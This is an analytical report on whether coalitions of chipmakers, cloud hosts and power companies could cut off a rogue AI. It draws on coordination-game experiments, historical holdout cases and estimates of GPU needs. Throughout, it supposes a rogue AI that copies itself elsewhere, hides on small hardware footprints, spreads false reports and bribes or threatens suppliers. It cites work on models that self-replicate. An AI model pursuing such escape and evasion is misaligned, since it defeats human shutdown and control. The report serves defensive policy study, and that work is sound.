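Weber's experiment started from the observation that large groups almost never coordinate well in the laboratory, although large firms and communities often do. Weber's explanation is that most of these firms and communities started small and taught newcomers what to expect.

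In five control groups, all 12 people played from the start, and the minimum fell to 1 in every group. In nine other sessions, two people played first and the rest joined later, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. The newcomers had seen the minimum in every earlier round. When these groups first played with all 12 members, the minimum was 7 in three groups, between 3 and 5 in three, and 1 in three. By the fourth round at full size, 30% of their players chose 7, compared with 5% in the control groups. The evidence is only suggestive because there were so few groups, and when Weber compares whole groups instead of individual players, the difference only just passes a lenient statistical test.

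Growth failed in all three sessions where newcomers had not seen the earlier rounds. The minimum was 1 by the time the group had eight members, and most newcomers had chosen less than 7 on their first turn. In a related experiment, a player acting as manager decided when to add people. All four managers added them too quickly, but two started again, added people more slowly, and ended with 12 players each and minimums of 6 and 7.

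In one group, the minimum choice fell by 1 when somebody joined. Members drew the wrong lesson from this, coming to expect the drop and lowering their choices in advance. A coalition that had lost a member at each expansion might likewise come to expect defections.

Under Weber's method, the first two players got the full reward for coordinating, because the people waiting to join had no effect on the minimum. A coalition usually lacks this advantage. If two out of 20 hosting firms refuse to serve a rogue AI, the other 18 can still serve it, and the two have gained nothing. Slow growth is therefore better suited to a rehearsal in which suppliers learn to trust each other, for example by jointly refusing ordinary criminals. It could work during a real emergency only if the first few members already controlled an input the AI needed.

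### Choosing partners and competing with rivals

In the main part of the experiment by Riedl and colleagues, players chose whom to interact with in each round, and two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's reward depended on the lowest effort among that player's partners, and shrank in proportion if the player had fewer partners. The table compares these groups with fixed groups, in which everyone had to interact with everyone else.

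| Players in the group | Average minimum, fixed groups | Average minimum, free choice of partners | Increase in total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.93 | 6.27 | 45% |
| 24 | 1.00 | 5.41 | 64% |

The groups of 24 matter most, because nothing else had brought groups that large to the highest contribution level. Only three groups of this size played under each set of rules, but all three with free choice did far better than any of the three without it.

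In the groups of eight, players shut out their lowest-contributing partner 38.5% of the time, but shut out partners who had matched or exceeded their own contribution less than 1% of the time. About 72% of the lowest contributors responded by raising their effort, and the others then let them back in. In about half the cases, shutting someone out reduced the player's own earnings in that round. After roughly ten rounds, nearly everyone was dealing with everyone else and choosing 7, so players rarely needed to exclude anyone.

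Exclusion hurt low contributors, which gave them a reason to contribute more. Coalition members could similarly penalize a defector by refusing to trade with it. Exclusion also protected the players who used it, because a low contributor they had shut out no longer affected their rewards. Expelling a defector from a coalition would not protect the other members in this way, because the defector could go on supplying the AI.

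The players also had time to learn. In the groups of 24, the share of possible partnerships that were active fell from 88% in the first round to 59% in the third, before recovering. A few bad rounds cost each player a few cents, but a rogue AI could use a few weeks of supplies to stock up or copy itself elsewhere.

Competition between groups can also raise the minimum. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) made groups compete to outperform each other, and Riedl and colleagues report that this made them more likely to settle at higher levels. Weber counts such competition among the few changes in incentives that have helped groups of seven or eight. These groups were competing to coordinate best, whereas governments in Shulman's scenario compete for the technology the AI offers, which makes coordination harder.

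### Promises and an uncertain target

Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment in which players announced the numbers they intended to pick. The announcements were free and non-binding, but they helped groups reach the best outcome quickly. Weber cautions that large groups have difficulty coordinating even when they can communicate.

*One bad apple spoils the barrel?* reports an experiment that shows how much promises can achieve and when they fail. In Vienna, 580 students played in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and if the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to reach the threshold individually, while under the summation rule only the group's total mattered. Some groups knew the exact threshold, and others knew only the range it would come from.

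Each student made the decision twice, in a different group each time, and did not know the first result when making the second decision. Before the second decision, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution, and all ten members could see the pledges. The table gives the share of groups that reached a known threshold, or their average chance of reaching an uncertain one.

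| Rule | Threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 15 tokens from each member | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest-link | Somewhere from 10 to 20 from each | 2% | 15% |
| Summation | 150 tokens in total | 30% | 60% |
| Summation | Somewhere from 100 to 200 in total | 37% | 50% |

When groups knew the threshold and could make promises, the weakest-link groups did best of all. Even a small amount of uncertainty about the threshold hurt them, although in theory they could still have coordinated, because any common contribution within the range of possible thresholds was stable. When the threshold could be anything from 14 to 16, their average chance of success was 46%.

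Average contributions hardly changed when the threshold became uncertain, but 5% of the students under the weakest-link rule now gave nothing, and 17% gave fewer than 15 tokens. Generous members could make up for low contributions under the summation rule, but not under the weakest-link rule. Four weakest-link groups out of ten had no chance of reaching the threshold because at least one member had given less than its lowest possible value.

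A coalition would face this kind of uncertainty, because it would not know exactly how many chips the AI already had or how many it needed. If the AI needed several defectors, the coalition's position would be closer to the summation rule, where not knowing the threshold did little harm in Vienna. But in earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, which also used the summation rule, uncertainty cut success from 80% of groups to 7%. The students in Vienna mostly kept their pledges, while Barrett and Dannenberg's subjects contributed only about half of what they had promised.

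If any single supplier could meet the AI's need, the coalition would do well to give its members one exact standard, such as a list of checks that every large customer must pass. Members could promise to meet it and see whether others had, which they can't do with a vague duty to be careful. The standard might still be too low or needlessly strict.

### From ten people to eighty

Most of these experiments used groups of no more than 16, and game theorists usually treat ten players as a large group. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues tested that assumption in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (2020). They linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and recruited 1,246 people to play in groups of either ten or 78 to 90.

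The players were depositors in an imaginary bank, and in each of 50 rounds they chose whether to withdraw their money or wait. If all of them waited, each got back twice the deposit. In a risky version, waiting was the better choice only if fewer than 30% withdrew, and in a safer version, only if fewer than half did. Unlike in the minimum-effort game, cooperation in both versions can succeed despite some defectors, as a coalition can when the AI needs many suppliers.

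In the safer version, every group settled on waiting, whatever its size. In the risky version, all eight large groups ended in a bank run. Of the 12 small groups, five ended in a run, five settled on waiting, and two kept switching between the two, following random on-screen announcements that everyone knew were meaningless.

Large and small groups had started out much alike, so the difference came from how people reacted to each other afterwards. In one set of large groups playing the risky version, 31% withdrew in the first round that counted, almost exactly the share at which withdrawing became the better choice. In the safer version, 23% withdrew, far below the 50% threshold. A large coalition would therefore need a wide margin. Even if it could still succeed after losing 30% of its members, early defections well short of that might persuade the rest that it was about to fail.

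These results also limit how far the Vienna experiment applies. Nine groups of ten succeeded there with a known threshold and pledges, but that is little evidence of how 200 power companies would act, though it is more relevant to a handful of chipmakers.

### Friends, teams and language models

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. They argue that the original experiments left out much of what helps people coordinate in ordinary life, where they usually talk, deal with the same partners again and see what others do. Each of these tends to raise effort in the laboratory, as do lower costs of effort and a less attractive safe option.

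The survey makes a good case that groups can avoid coordination failure, but its evidence that failure is rare is weaker, partly because much of it comes from pairs or small groups. Five years later, Riedl and colleagues still found that stable, fully efficient outcomes were virtually absent from earlier experiments with more than seven players. Large organisations that coordinate well are also poor evidence of how the average attempt turns out, because those that failed to coordinate may have broken up or never grown.

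*The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2019) reports that groups whose members feel close to one another are more likely to reach the better outcomes in weak-link games. This seems to be mainly because they expect more of each other, rather than because they care more about each other. Chipmakers that have worked together for decades might have such expectations, but rival governments mostly would not.

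An AI's suppliers would also be organisations rather than individuals. Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams replaced individual players in five-player games and coordinated better than individuals did. This gives some reason to think companies would coordinate better than individual students.

Some companies may leave such decisions to AI agents. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 openly published language models play a minimum-effort game with ten players and five rounds. It was the easiest of their six games, with 64% of play close to the best outcome, compared with 2.4% in a public goods game where players earned more by keeping their tokens. Human groups usually drift towards lower effort in the minimum-effort game. The models may have had an advantage because copies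 of the same model can expect each other to reason alike. They may also have learned about this well-known game in training. Agents from competing companies, with different instructions, would be a harder test.

### What changes with real suppliers

The small stakes in these experiments probably make their results too pessimistic. The size of the sums matters less than the ratio between what a player saves by slacking and what that player loses if the group fails. This ratio is one half in the game by van Huyck and colleagues, but one hundredth for a supplier that would lose a hundred times as much from the group's failure as it would save by slacking. To justify doing its part alongside 15 other suppliers that decide independently, such a supplier would have to be about 74% sure that each of them will do the same, rather than over 95% sure.

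Dong and colleagues describe a theoretical rule that makes a similar prediction and that experiments tend to support. It predicts high effort if the number of players is smaller than the benefit of a higher minimum divided by the cost of effort. In the original game that ratio is 2, which fits the success of pairs and the trouble that trios have. For suppliers who stood to lose a hundred times what they would gain, it would be 100. Devetag and Ortmann also report that groups coordinate better when the best outcome is more rewarding. But no experiment has tested the rule with ruinous losses, and suppliers who doubted that the AI was dangerous would not expect such losses.

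The basic game is also too pessimistic because its players can't make contracts, pass laws or punish each other. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that letting players fine one another after each round improves results, and governments can do much more than that to a company in their jurisdiction.

Other differences would make coordination against a rogue AI harder than in the laboratory. In the experiments, an experimenter with no stake in the game tells players the true result of every round. A rogue AI could spread false reports of defections, and players who believe the minimum is low soon lower their own effort. It could also bribe or threaten the most hesitant member, whereas low choices in the laboratory come only from the players' own caution or confusion.

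The most important difference from a supply cutoff is that everyone in the basic game earns the most when the whole group picks 7. Pledges, leaders and a shared history all work by convincing people that the others will do their part. That is enough for players who already want the group to succeed, but not for a supplier that would gain more from selling to the AI than it would lose from the harm. If all its competitors credibly promised not to sell, the main effect would be that this supplier could charge the AI more.

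## What one holdout did in past joint efforts

The students in these games risked a few dollars by trusting one another. Governments and companies have faced similar choices with far more at stake, and some became holdouts, withholding cooperation that a joint effort needed. This section compares four such efforts: the eradication of smallpox, the Western ban on selling military technology to the Soviet bloc, the campaign to force the forum Kiwi Farms offline, and the refusal to sell China the most advanced chip-printing machines. All four are famous, so they aren't a representative sample. They can show how a holdout does damage but not how often.

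### Smallpox and the last countries

A disease dies out in a country when so many people are immune that each patient infects, on average, fewer than one other person. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, turns this into a condition for the whole world. If one case would cause R₀ new cases in a population with no immunity, the share of people who must be immune is

p_c = 1 − 1/R₀

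For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the share is 83%. If pᵢ is the share immunised in country i, the disease disappears everywhere only if

min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ p_c

Disease eradication follows the weakest-link rule with a fixed threshold. After a country eliminates a disease, it can still spread back from a neighbour, as smallpox did from South Africa to Botswana.

Barrett then asks what the last infected country would do once all the others had eliminated the disease. Eliminating it there too would free the whole world of the disease, but the country would weigh only its own costs and benefits. If it would gain, it needs only an assurance that the others will do their part. If it would lose, somebody has to pay or force it to act. Vaccination abroad makes a loss more likely, because fewer infected travellers arrive and the last country has less to fear from the disease. On Hirshleifer's island,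 by contrast, a neighbour's higher wall made one's own wall more worth building.

For most countries, smallpox was the easier kind of problem. Barrett's later article *Eradication versus control* reports that India gained about $150 million a year from eradication, for an extra cost of about $17 million. By the earlier test, in which p must exceed g/h, India needed at most an 11% chance that everyone else would finish, even if it counted only one year's benefit. India had tried to eliminate smallpox by itself but failed because it lacked the technical and managerial skill, so it needed help from other countries.

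The United States had good reason to provide that help, because it stood to save about $150 million a year, mainly on vaccinations. Barrett values those savings at around $5 billion in total, against about $100 million for all the international funding, so the United States would have saved far more than it spent even if it had paid the whole bill. It was the kind of very keen member that makes agreements stable in the model by Caparrós and Finus.

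Even so, donors were slow to fund smallpox eradication. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved the campaign's first budget by only two votes, and for seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett (2007) suggests in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the United States hoped others would contribute, and that eradication had no opponents at home but no strong lobby either. Donors eventually provided $98 million and the infected countries $200 million, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. Barrett concludes that the effort very nearly failed, although in theory free riding should not have hindered either the vaccination or the funding.

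Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries when the intensified campaign began in 1967, and in five by September 1973. One of the five, Ethiopia, had been the last to join. According to the chapter *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen* in *Smallpox and its Eradication*, the WHO's history of the campaign, the Ethiopian government refused even exploratory visits for nearly three years. An American malaria adviser and his Ethiopian counterpart had persuaded the health minister that a smallpox programme would ruin their malaria campaign, which employed 8,000 people. In October 1969 a subordinate approved a visit while the minister was abroad, and two WHO officials flew in immediately. The minister was displeased, but gave them two weeks to write a plan.

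Work against smallpox in Ethiopia began in 1971 with fewer than 100 staff and volunteers, who travelled mainly on foot and by mule. The disease turned out to be mild there and a minor concern compared with the country's other health problems, so Ethiopia fit Barrett's description of a reluctant last country much better than India did. It received more money and staff once Asia was free of smallpox in 1975, and had its last case in August 1976.

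Somalia had joined the campaign, but its officials hid an outbreak. The country was close to war with Ethiopia, and they did not want it to bear the stigma of being the last infected country. *Somalia and Djibouti*, the next chapter of the WHO history, recounts that the hospital in Mogadishu officially registered 34 smallpox patients in 1976, while its unofficial register listed more than 500. Outsiders had little idea of this. Remarks from late 1976 on the Lasker Foundation's website describe containment in Mogadishu as "rapid and thorough".

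When the WHO asked to search the rest of Somalia, the health minister demanded at least $2 million first. The WHO considered this exorbitant and did not have the money, although eradication would save the United States alone that much every five days. In January 1977 a Somali representative accepted $350,000 and six more epidemiologists. The search found smallpox all over the south, and Somalia recorded 3,229 cases that year. The WHO spent $6.1 million there between 1977 and 1979, three times what the minister had asked for. The world's last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977.

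Ethiopia and Somalia could each keep smallpox alive on their own, but only while they held out. Their delay wasted time and money and led to more deaths, but eradication was still possible once they cooperated. Because a virus can't bargain and nobody else was offering Ethiopia a reward for refusing, modest help was enough to win it over.

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. Barrett lists failed attempts against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria, and polio persists two decades after the 2005 target date for eradicating it. Some of these campaigns failed for biological reasons, but the record suggests that success is rare even when nobody gains from failure.

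### Milling machines for Soviet submarines

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export bans through a committee called CoCom, which had 16 members by 1987. The Soviet Union wanted a machine tool precise enough to cut very smooth submarine propellers, which make a submarine quieter and harder to track, but it could not legally buy one from these countries.

The Christian Science Monitor traced the deal to 1980. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, wanted the $17 million contract and colluded with the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg to get it. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* identifies the buyer as Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB. In 1983 and 1984 Toshiba Machine delivered eight milling machines, and Kongsberg supplied the computer equipment to control them. Lawyers Toshiba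 hired to investigate found that the subsidiary's top management had knowingly authorised the sale.

All 16 governments had banned the sale and none had defected, but one company in each of two countries was enough to defeat the ban. The number of governments in a coalition can therefore badly understate how many parties have to comply, because each government has to make every capable firm in its territory comply too.

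American officials said the machines had let the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. An official text in the Reagan Library (1987) calls the sale an "unfortunate, yet graphic, example" of the harm such leaks can do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company replied that the Soviets already had French equipment for this. Norwegian police then found earlier sales. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, their report counted 140 computerised milling devices that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold to the Soviet Union through other countries between 1974 and 1984. The police also saw signs that American companies had broken the rules.

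If the Soviets had been buying such equipment for a decade, it is hard to say how much difference Toshiba's eight machines made. That weakens the case against Toshiba but makes CoCom look worse, because several sellers would have been getting around its ban for years before one of them caused a scandal.

The punishment was late and uneven. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives only for supplying parts and software after the main sale, because a three-year time limit had run out on the sale of the machines.

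The United States had more leverage because Toshiba sold so much there. Members of Congress proposed banning the group's products for two to five years, and the Los Angeles Times (1987) describes a Japanese minister's emergency trip to Washington to argue against the ban. Tech Monitor reported that the US government had suspended the general permission under which Toshiba and Kongsberg bought American goods, so officials had to approve each sensitive item. Import sanctions followed, and officials were still working out how they applied to two moulding machines from a closed car-parts plant in Canada in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Toshiba-Kongsberg Sanctions; Contract or Binding Agreement Exception (19 CFR 12.142(b)(2))* (1991). A policy paper in the CIA's files opposed making such sanctions mandatory and favoured working with Japan and Norway to strengthen their export controls.

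The contract was worth little more than a thousandth of the Toshiba group's $13 billion in annual sales, so the group as a whole had a strong reason to refuse it. But the parent company said it had known nothing about the deal, and the subsidiary's managers needed orders for their own business. A threat against a large company works only if it worries the people making the sale. No penalty could bring back the machines, which could go on cutting propellers for years.

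### The forum that ten firms could not remove

Kiwi Farms is an online forum whose members harass people, some of whom have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent police to the home of a Canadian trans activist, who responded by campaigning to make internet companies drop the site. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, tracked the results using the forum's 10 million posts and estimates of its web traffic.

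Like an AI, a controversial website needs several inputs at once: a domain name, a host for its servers, network carriers to connect it, and protection against attackers who flood it with traffic to knock it offline. Long before 2022, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and hundreds of hosting providers had banned one such site, Kiwi Farms, with no visible effect on its activity.

This time, companies cut the forum off quickly. Cloudflare, which had protected it from attacks for years, dropped it on 3 September, citing a threat to human life. The forum switched to DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, which dropped it two days later, and then to DiamWall, which dropped it on 15 September. It was completely down from 19 to 26 September. It then ran for almost a month until it was blocked by Zayo, one of about 15 top-tier carriers in the world. It was down again from 23 to 29 October. Within about two months,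 at least ten firms had refused it some kind of service, including four of the top-tier carriers. After 30 October, it stayed up for the rest of the year with only short interruptions.

The hosting companies that kept the forum running included VanwaTech, which advertised its neutrality, and 1776 Solutions, which the forum's owner had founded. Carriers that had not joined the refusals took over its traffic, and users turned to the messaging service Telegram to talk and learn where the forum had moved. The operators stopped looking for a supplier of protection against attacks and built their own system from open-source software.

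The campaign cut the forum's posts, active users and traffic by about half. Some 87% of casual users left, but about half of the core members stayed and posted almost as often as before. Publicity also brought in nearly 1,500 newcomers, who were unusually abusive for their first few weeks. Vu and colleagues conclude that the campaign failed if its goal was to remove the forum, and suspect that no industry effort could have done much better. By mid-2023, the forum had moved mainly to the dark web and was struggling to return to the ordinary web.

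The campaigners gave up before the forum's owner did. They posted nearly 900 tweets on the busiest day in August but almost none a few weeks later, after the forum went down. "Kiwi Farms is dead, and I am moving on to the next campaign," the activist wrote. A coalition against a rogue AI might also stop too early if it mistook an outage for a permanent shutdown.

One supplier changed its mind about a cutoff because it was nearly the last one left. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates for dark-web sites, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates in three days. Its support staff received threats, but also a polite message pointing out that only two organisations issue such certificates. Harica postponed the decision the next day. In the mouse experiments, people were less willing to do harm when they knew their choice might be decisive. Harica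 apparently felt the same reluctance about refusing service, since a refusal might have left the forum with no supplier. A coalition that relies on suppliers' consciences should expect some of them to see the cutoff itself as the harm.

Vu and colleagues doubt that court orders would have worked better, because a regulator would need a new one each time the forum moved, which could take months. They think a takedown is more likely to last if police can arrest the person who keeps rebuilding the site. Police can't arrest an AI, but a forum needs very little hardware, so its survival is most relevant to an AI that is trying only to survive.

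### Lithography machines for China

Chipmakers print their most advanced circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines, and since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has refused to let it export them to China. The refusal therefore depends on one manufacturer and a few governments.

China's chipmakers have had to rely on an older technology, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), these machines can print 28-nanometre-class features in a single exposure, and chipmakers can reach 7 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times. The extra exposures take time and can introduce more errors. This technical limit is the clearest effect of the ban. Its effect on the number of working chips is much harder to establish, because other export controls affect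 the same factories and chipmakers rarely publish their failure rates.

The ban seems to have hurt Chinese AI less than Chinese lithography. InternetUA's *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (2026) quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying that Chinese engineers have practically caught up with the United States despite severely limited resources. The article puts China's lag at about half a year. That is a rough impression, and Chinese AI companies might have been further ahead without the ban. Still, an input that is impossible to buy may not be essential to what the coalition wants to prevent.

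China has responded by trying to create its own supplier. In July 2026 ChinaTechNews.com reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines, with the first due that year at three Chinese chipmakers. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. The scale is still small, with a target of five machines a year against ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

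The news still surprised people. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day, and a month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s. Five machines a year is hardly commercial scale, so the forecast may yet be right. But a coalition that used such an estimate to judge how long a cutoff would last should allow for a large error.

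EUV is further off. James reports that China has a prototype machine that has produced no chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, exhibited a prototype of the light source, the central component of such a machine, and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. The company expects mass production to take another three to five years. Even if it keeps to that schedule, the ban will have denied China a domestic source of EUV machines for at least ten years.

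The main threat to this cutoff has come from a new supplier rather than a defector. A coalition against a rogue AI could face the same problem. The AI would find it very hard to build a lithography industry in secret, but if China builds one for its own reasons, one more government will have to refuse the AI. China may be unwilling to cooperate, because the existing members spent years trying to hold it back.

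### Sources, substitutes and leverage

The table puts the same questions to all four cases.

| | Smallpox | CoCom | Kiwi Farms | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act? | Every infected country, 31 in 1967 | 16 governments and all their capable firms | Every firm able to host or connect a website | One manufacturer and a few governments |
| Who did not? | Ethiopia until 1971; Somalia, which hid cases in 1976 | At least two firms | A few hosts and many carriers | No known holdout |
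| What did the holdout supply? | A place for the virus to spread | Eight milling machines and their controls | Hosting and connections | Nothing |
| How long did the effort last? | Almost 11 years | Decades, with illegal sales from at least 1974 | About two months at full strength | Since 2019 |
| What happened to the holdout? | It received money, vaccine and staff | Courts and the US government punished it | It faced no comparable penalty | Does not apply |

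The number of parties that had to act explains only some of the results. The lithography ban needed the fewest and has held, while the campaign against Kiwi Farms needed the most and failed. But smallpox eradication succeeded even though it needed dozens of countries, and CoCom, which needed fewer governments, let some restricted goods through.

How easily the target could find a substitute explains more. The smallpox virus had no animal host to survive in once the last country was clear. China has spent years looking for a substitute for ASML's machines. The forum Kiwi Farms could replace a lost supplier within days or weeks, and for one input it needed no supplier at all. For a rogue AI, the difficulty would vary by input. Finding somewhere else to run a single copy would be more like Kiwi Farms' problem, and finding another source of new chips would be more like China's.

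Outsiders could also influence some holdouts much more than others. The WHO had no power to punish Ethiopia or Somalia, but it could pay for staff and vaccine, and both countries benefited from the result. Toshiba depended on American customers, so the United States could hurt it. VanwaTech sold itself as a host that would not censor, so disapproval from respectable companies did not threaten it much and may even have attracted customers. A coalition should therefore worry more about small suppliers whose business is serving people nobody else will serve than about large ones with many other customers. These small firms are unlikely to own enough chips to operate an AI at scale, but they could keep one running.

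Payment and punishment can come too late, depending on what the holdout has already supplied. Ethiopia's cooperation in 1971 was almost as useful as it would have been in 1967, except for the people who fell ill in between. Toshiba's remorse in 1987 did much less good, because the Soviets already had the machines. If a utility supplied a rogue AI with electricity and later changed its mind, the delay could matter a little or a lot, depending on whether the AI had already used the electricity to copy itself elsewhere.

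Apart from the virus, the targets were also people or governments, which could make them easier to cut off than a rogue AI in some ways and harder in others. Inconvenience drove away most of the forum's casual users, whereas a rogue AI has no casual users to lose and would not get bored. But the human targets had protections that an AI might lack. China could still trade legally in most goods, and Cloudflare at first defended serving Kiwi Farms because it did not want to police lawful speech. Fewer companies would defend serving an AI they knew to be dangerous, though an AI with a sympathetic story might still find a holdout like Harica.

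In two of the cases, pressure made the target's main activity smaller or more expensive without ending it. Kiwi Farms lost half its traffic, and Chinese chipmakers have to work harder for each advanced chip. Results like these might slow a rogue AI's growth, but they would leave it running.

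## How many suppliers exist and how little an AI needs

A rogue AI would find it harder to replace a lost supplier for some inputs than for others. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while tens of thousands of owners may have enough chips to run one copy of a large model.

### Suppliers from lithography to electricity

ASML could remain the only maker of commercial EUV machines for another decade. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) projects that China will reach commercial scale in the late 2030s. China talked of a breakthrough in October, but Jo (2026) still puts it far behind in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, and its order book is practically full for 2027 and 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött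 az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026). It also has 98.7% of the market for the older immersion machines, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*. ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers, and any that it could not replace could stop production just as ASML could.

Three companies outside China (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) can manufacture the most advanced processors. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. The Chinese company CXMT may become a fourth supplier. In a year, it raised its share of the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary memory used in the stacks, from 4% to 10%.

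Most of the finished chips go to a few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about 25%. The other 29% belongs to Chinese companies, AI developers such as SpaceXAI, specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and many smaller owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has no complete breakdown of these smaller owners, so the number of small firms renting out GPUs is unknown.

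New hosts keep appearing, including companies that used to mine cryptocurrency and already have power, cooling and a grid connection. Cambridge Judge Business School puts the AI and high-performance computing contracts of the publicly listed ones at over $70 billion in total. Some only rent out facilities, like Hut 8, which leased out a Louisiana campus for $7 billion over 15 years. Others, like IREN, run the GPUs themselves.

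The last column of the table is a rough estimate for an AI that is already running.

| Layer | Suppliers | Date | Main locations | When a refusal would bite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 1 | June 2026 | Netherlands | Years |
| Immersion DUV machines | 1 with 98.7% of the market | June 2026 | Netherlands | Years |
| Advanced chip factories | 3 companies outside China | 2026 | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Months if the AI is growing, otherwise years |
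| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | Mid-2026 | South Korea, United States | Months if the AI is growing, otherwise years |
| AI chip designers | 5 main ones (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei) | End of 2025 | United States, China | Months if the AI is growing, otherwise years |
| Largest owners of AI chips | 5 with 71% of computing power | End of 2025 | United States | Hours |
| Other owners, including small GPU-rental firms | No full count; 29% of computing power | End of 2025 | Worldwide | Hours |
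| Data-centre operators | No full count | 2026 | Worldwide | Hours |
| Power companies | About 3,000 in the United States, but usually one per site | 2026 | Local | Hours, or days and longer with backup power |

The layers with the fewest suppliers are also the furthest from the AI. SK Hynix sells memory to chip companies and has no say in who ends up using the chips. Epoch AI points out that even Nvidia's immediate customer may be a firm that assembles servers for somebody else. So a memory maker that wanted to cut off one AI would have to stop selling to everyone, or trust its customers to keep a promise not to let the AI use their chips. All three memory makers would have to do this, because Micron's 18% alone would probably be more than the AI could use. A cloud company only has to close one account, but the AI can then try another cloud company.

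### One copy, thousands of copies and a successor

An AI's need for chips can be estimated in Nvidia H100s, the unit Epoch AI also uses to compare different chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips do, so each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts. Rental prices vary, so the rents below assume a round $3 per chip per hour.

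Barnett puts the weights of a top open model at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 13 of them to hold the weights. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so one running copy needs two servers, or 16 chips, which leaves 280 gigabytes for working data. The 16 chips use about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as 18 average American homes, and cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year.

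Smaller models need far less hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on a single A100, an older chip, and a model with 122 billion on two H100s.

The number of chips needed to run thousands of copies depends heavily on what counts as a copy. AI companies serve many users at once from one set of weights in memory, and one set could serve many agents the same way. If 25 agents share a group of 16 chips, each has about 11 gigabytes of working memory, and 5,000 agents need 200 groups, or 3,200 chips. If each agent had its own group, they would need 80,000 chips.

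Training a successor takes more GPUs. Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model is 100,000. An AI that also ran experiments and tried to keep up with the leading companies might need a million, though that is a guess. The power requirement is realistic, since a million H100s would use 1.4 gigawatts, less than the capacity of the turbines regulators counted at Colossus 2.

| Purpose | H100s | Power | Rent per year | Share of world AI computing |
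|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 16 | 22 kW | $420,000 | 0.0001% |
| 5,000 agents, 25 to a set | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | $84 million | 0.02% |
| 5,000 agents, each with its own set | 80,000 | 112 MW | $2.1 billion | 0.5% |
| Training a successor | 100,000 | 140 MW | $2.6 billion | 0.7% |
| Training while keeping up with the leaders | 1,000,000 | 1.4 GW | $26 billion | 7% |

The shares use the world total of 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The true total was somewhat higher even then. Newer chips do the work of several H100s and have more memory, so the number of physical chips would be smaller.

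The gap between the first row and the last two is the main difficulty in finding the AI. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, that many more sites could run a model than could have trained it, and that the extra sites are smaller and harder to spot. The chips for one 100,000-chip training run could run 6,250 separate copies, each in its own building. A 140-megawatt site needs a large power supply that somebody has to approve, but an electricity company would not find 22 kilowatts in an office block unusual.

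### How many owners could meet each need alone

Even without a census of small owners, we can calculate the maximum number of owners with a given number of chips. The five largest companies have 71% of the 15 million H100-equivalents, which leaves about 4.35 million for everyone else. That is enough for at most 43 other owners to have 100,000 each, or at most four to have a million each. Adding the five largest companies gives the maximums in the table. The last column assumes that an owner can spare only a tenth of its chips because other customers are using the rest.

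| H100s the AI needs | Most owners who could supply them with all their chips | Most who could do so with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
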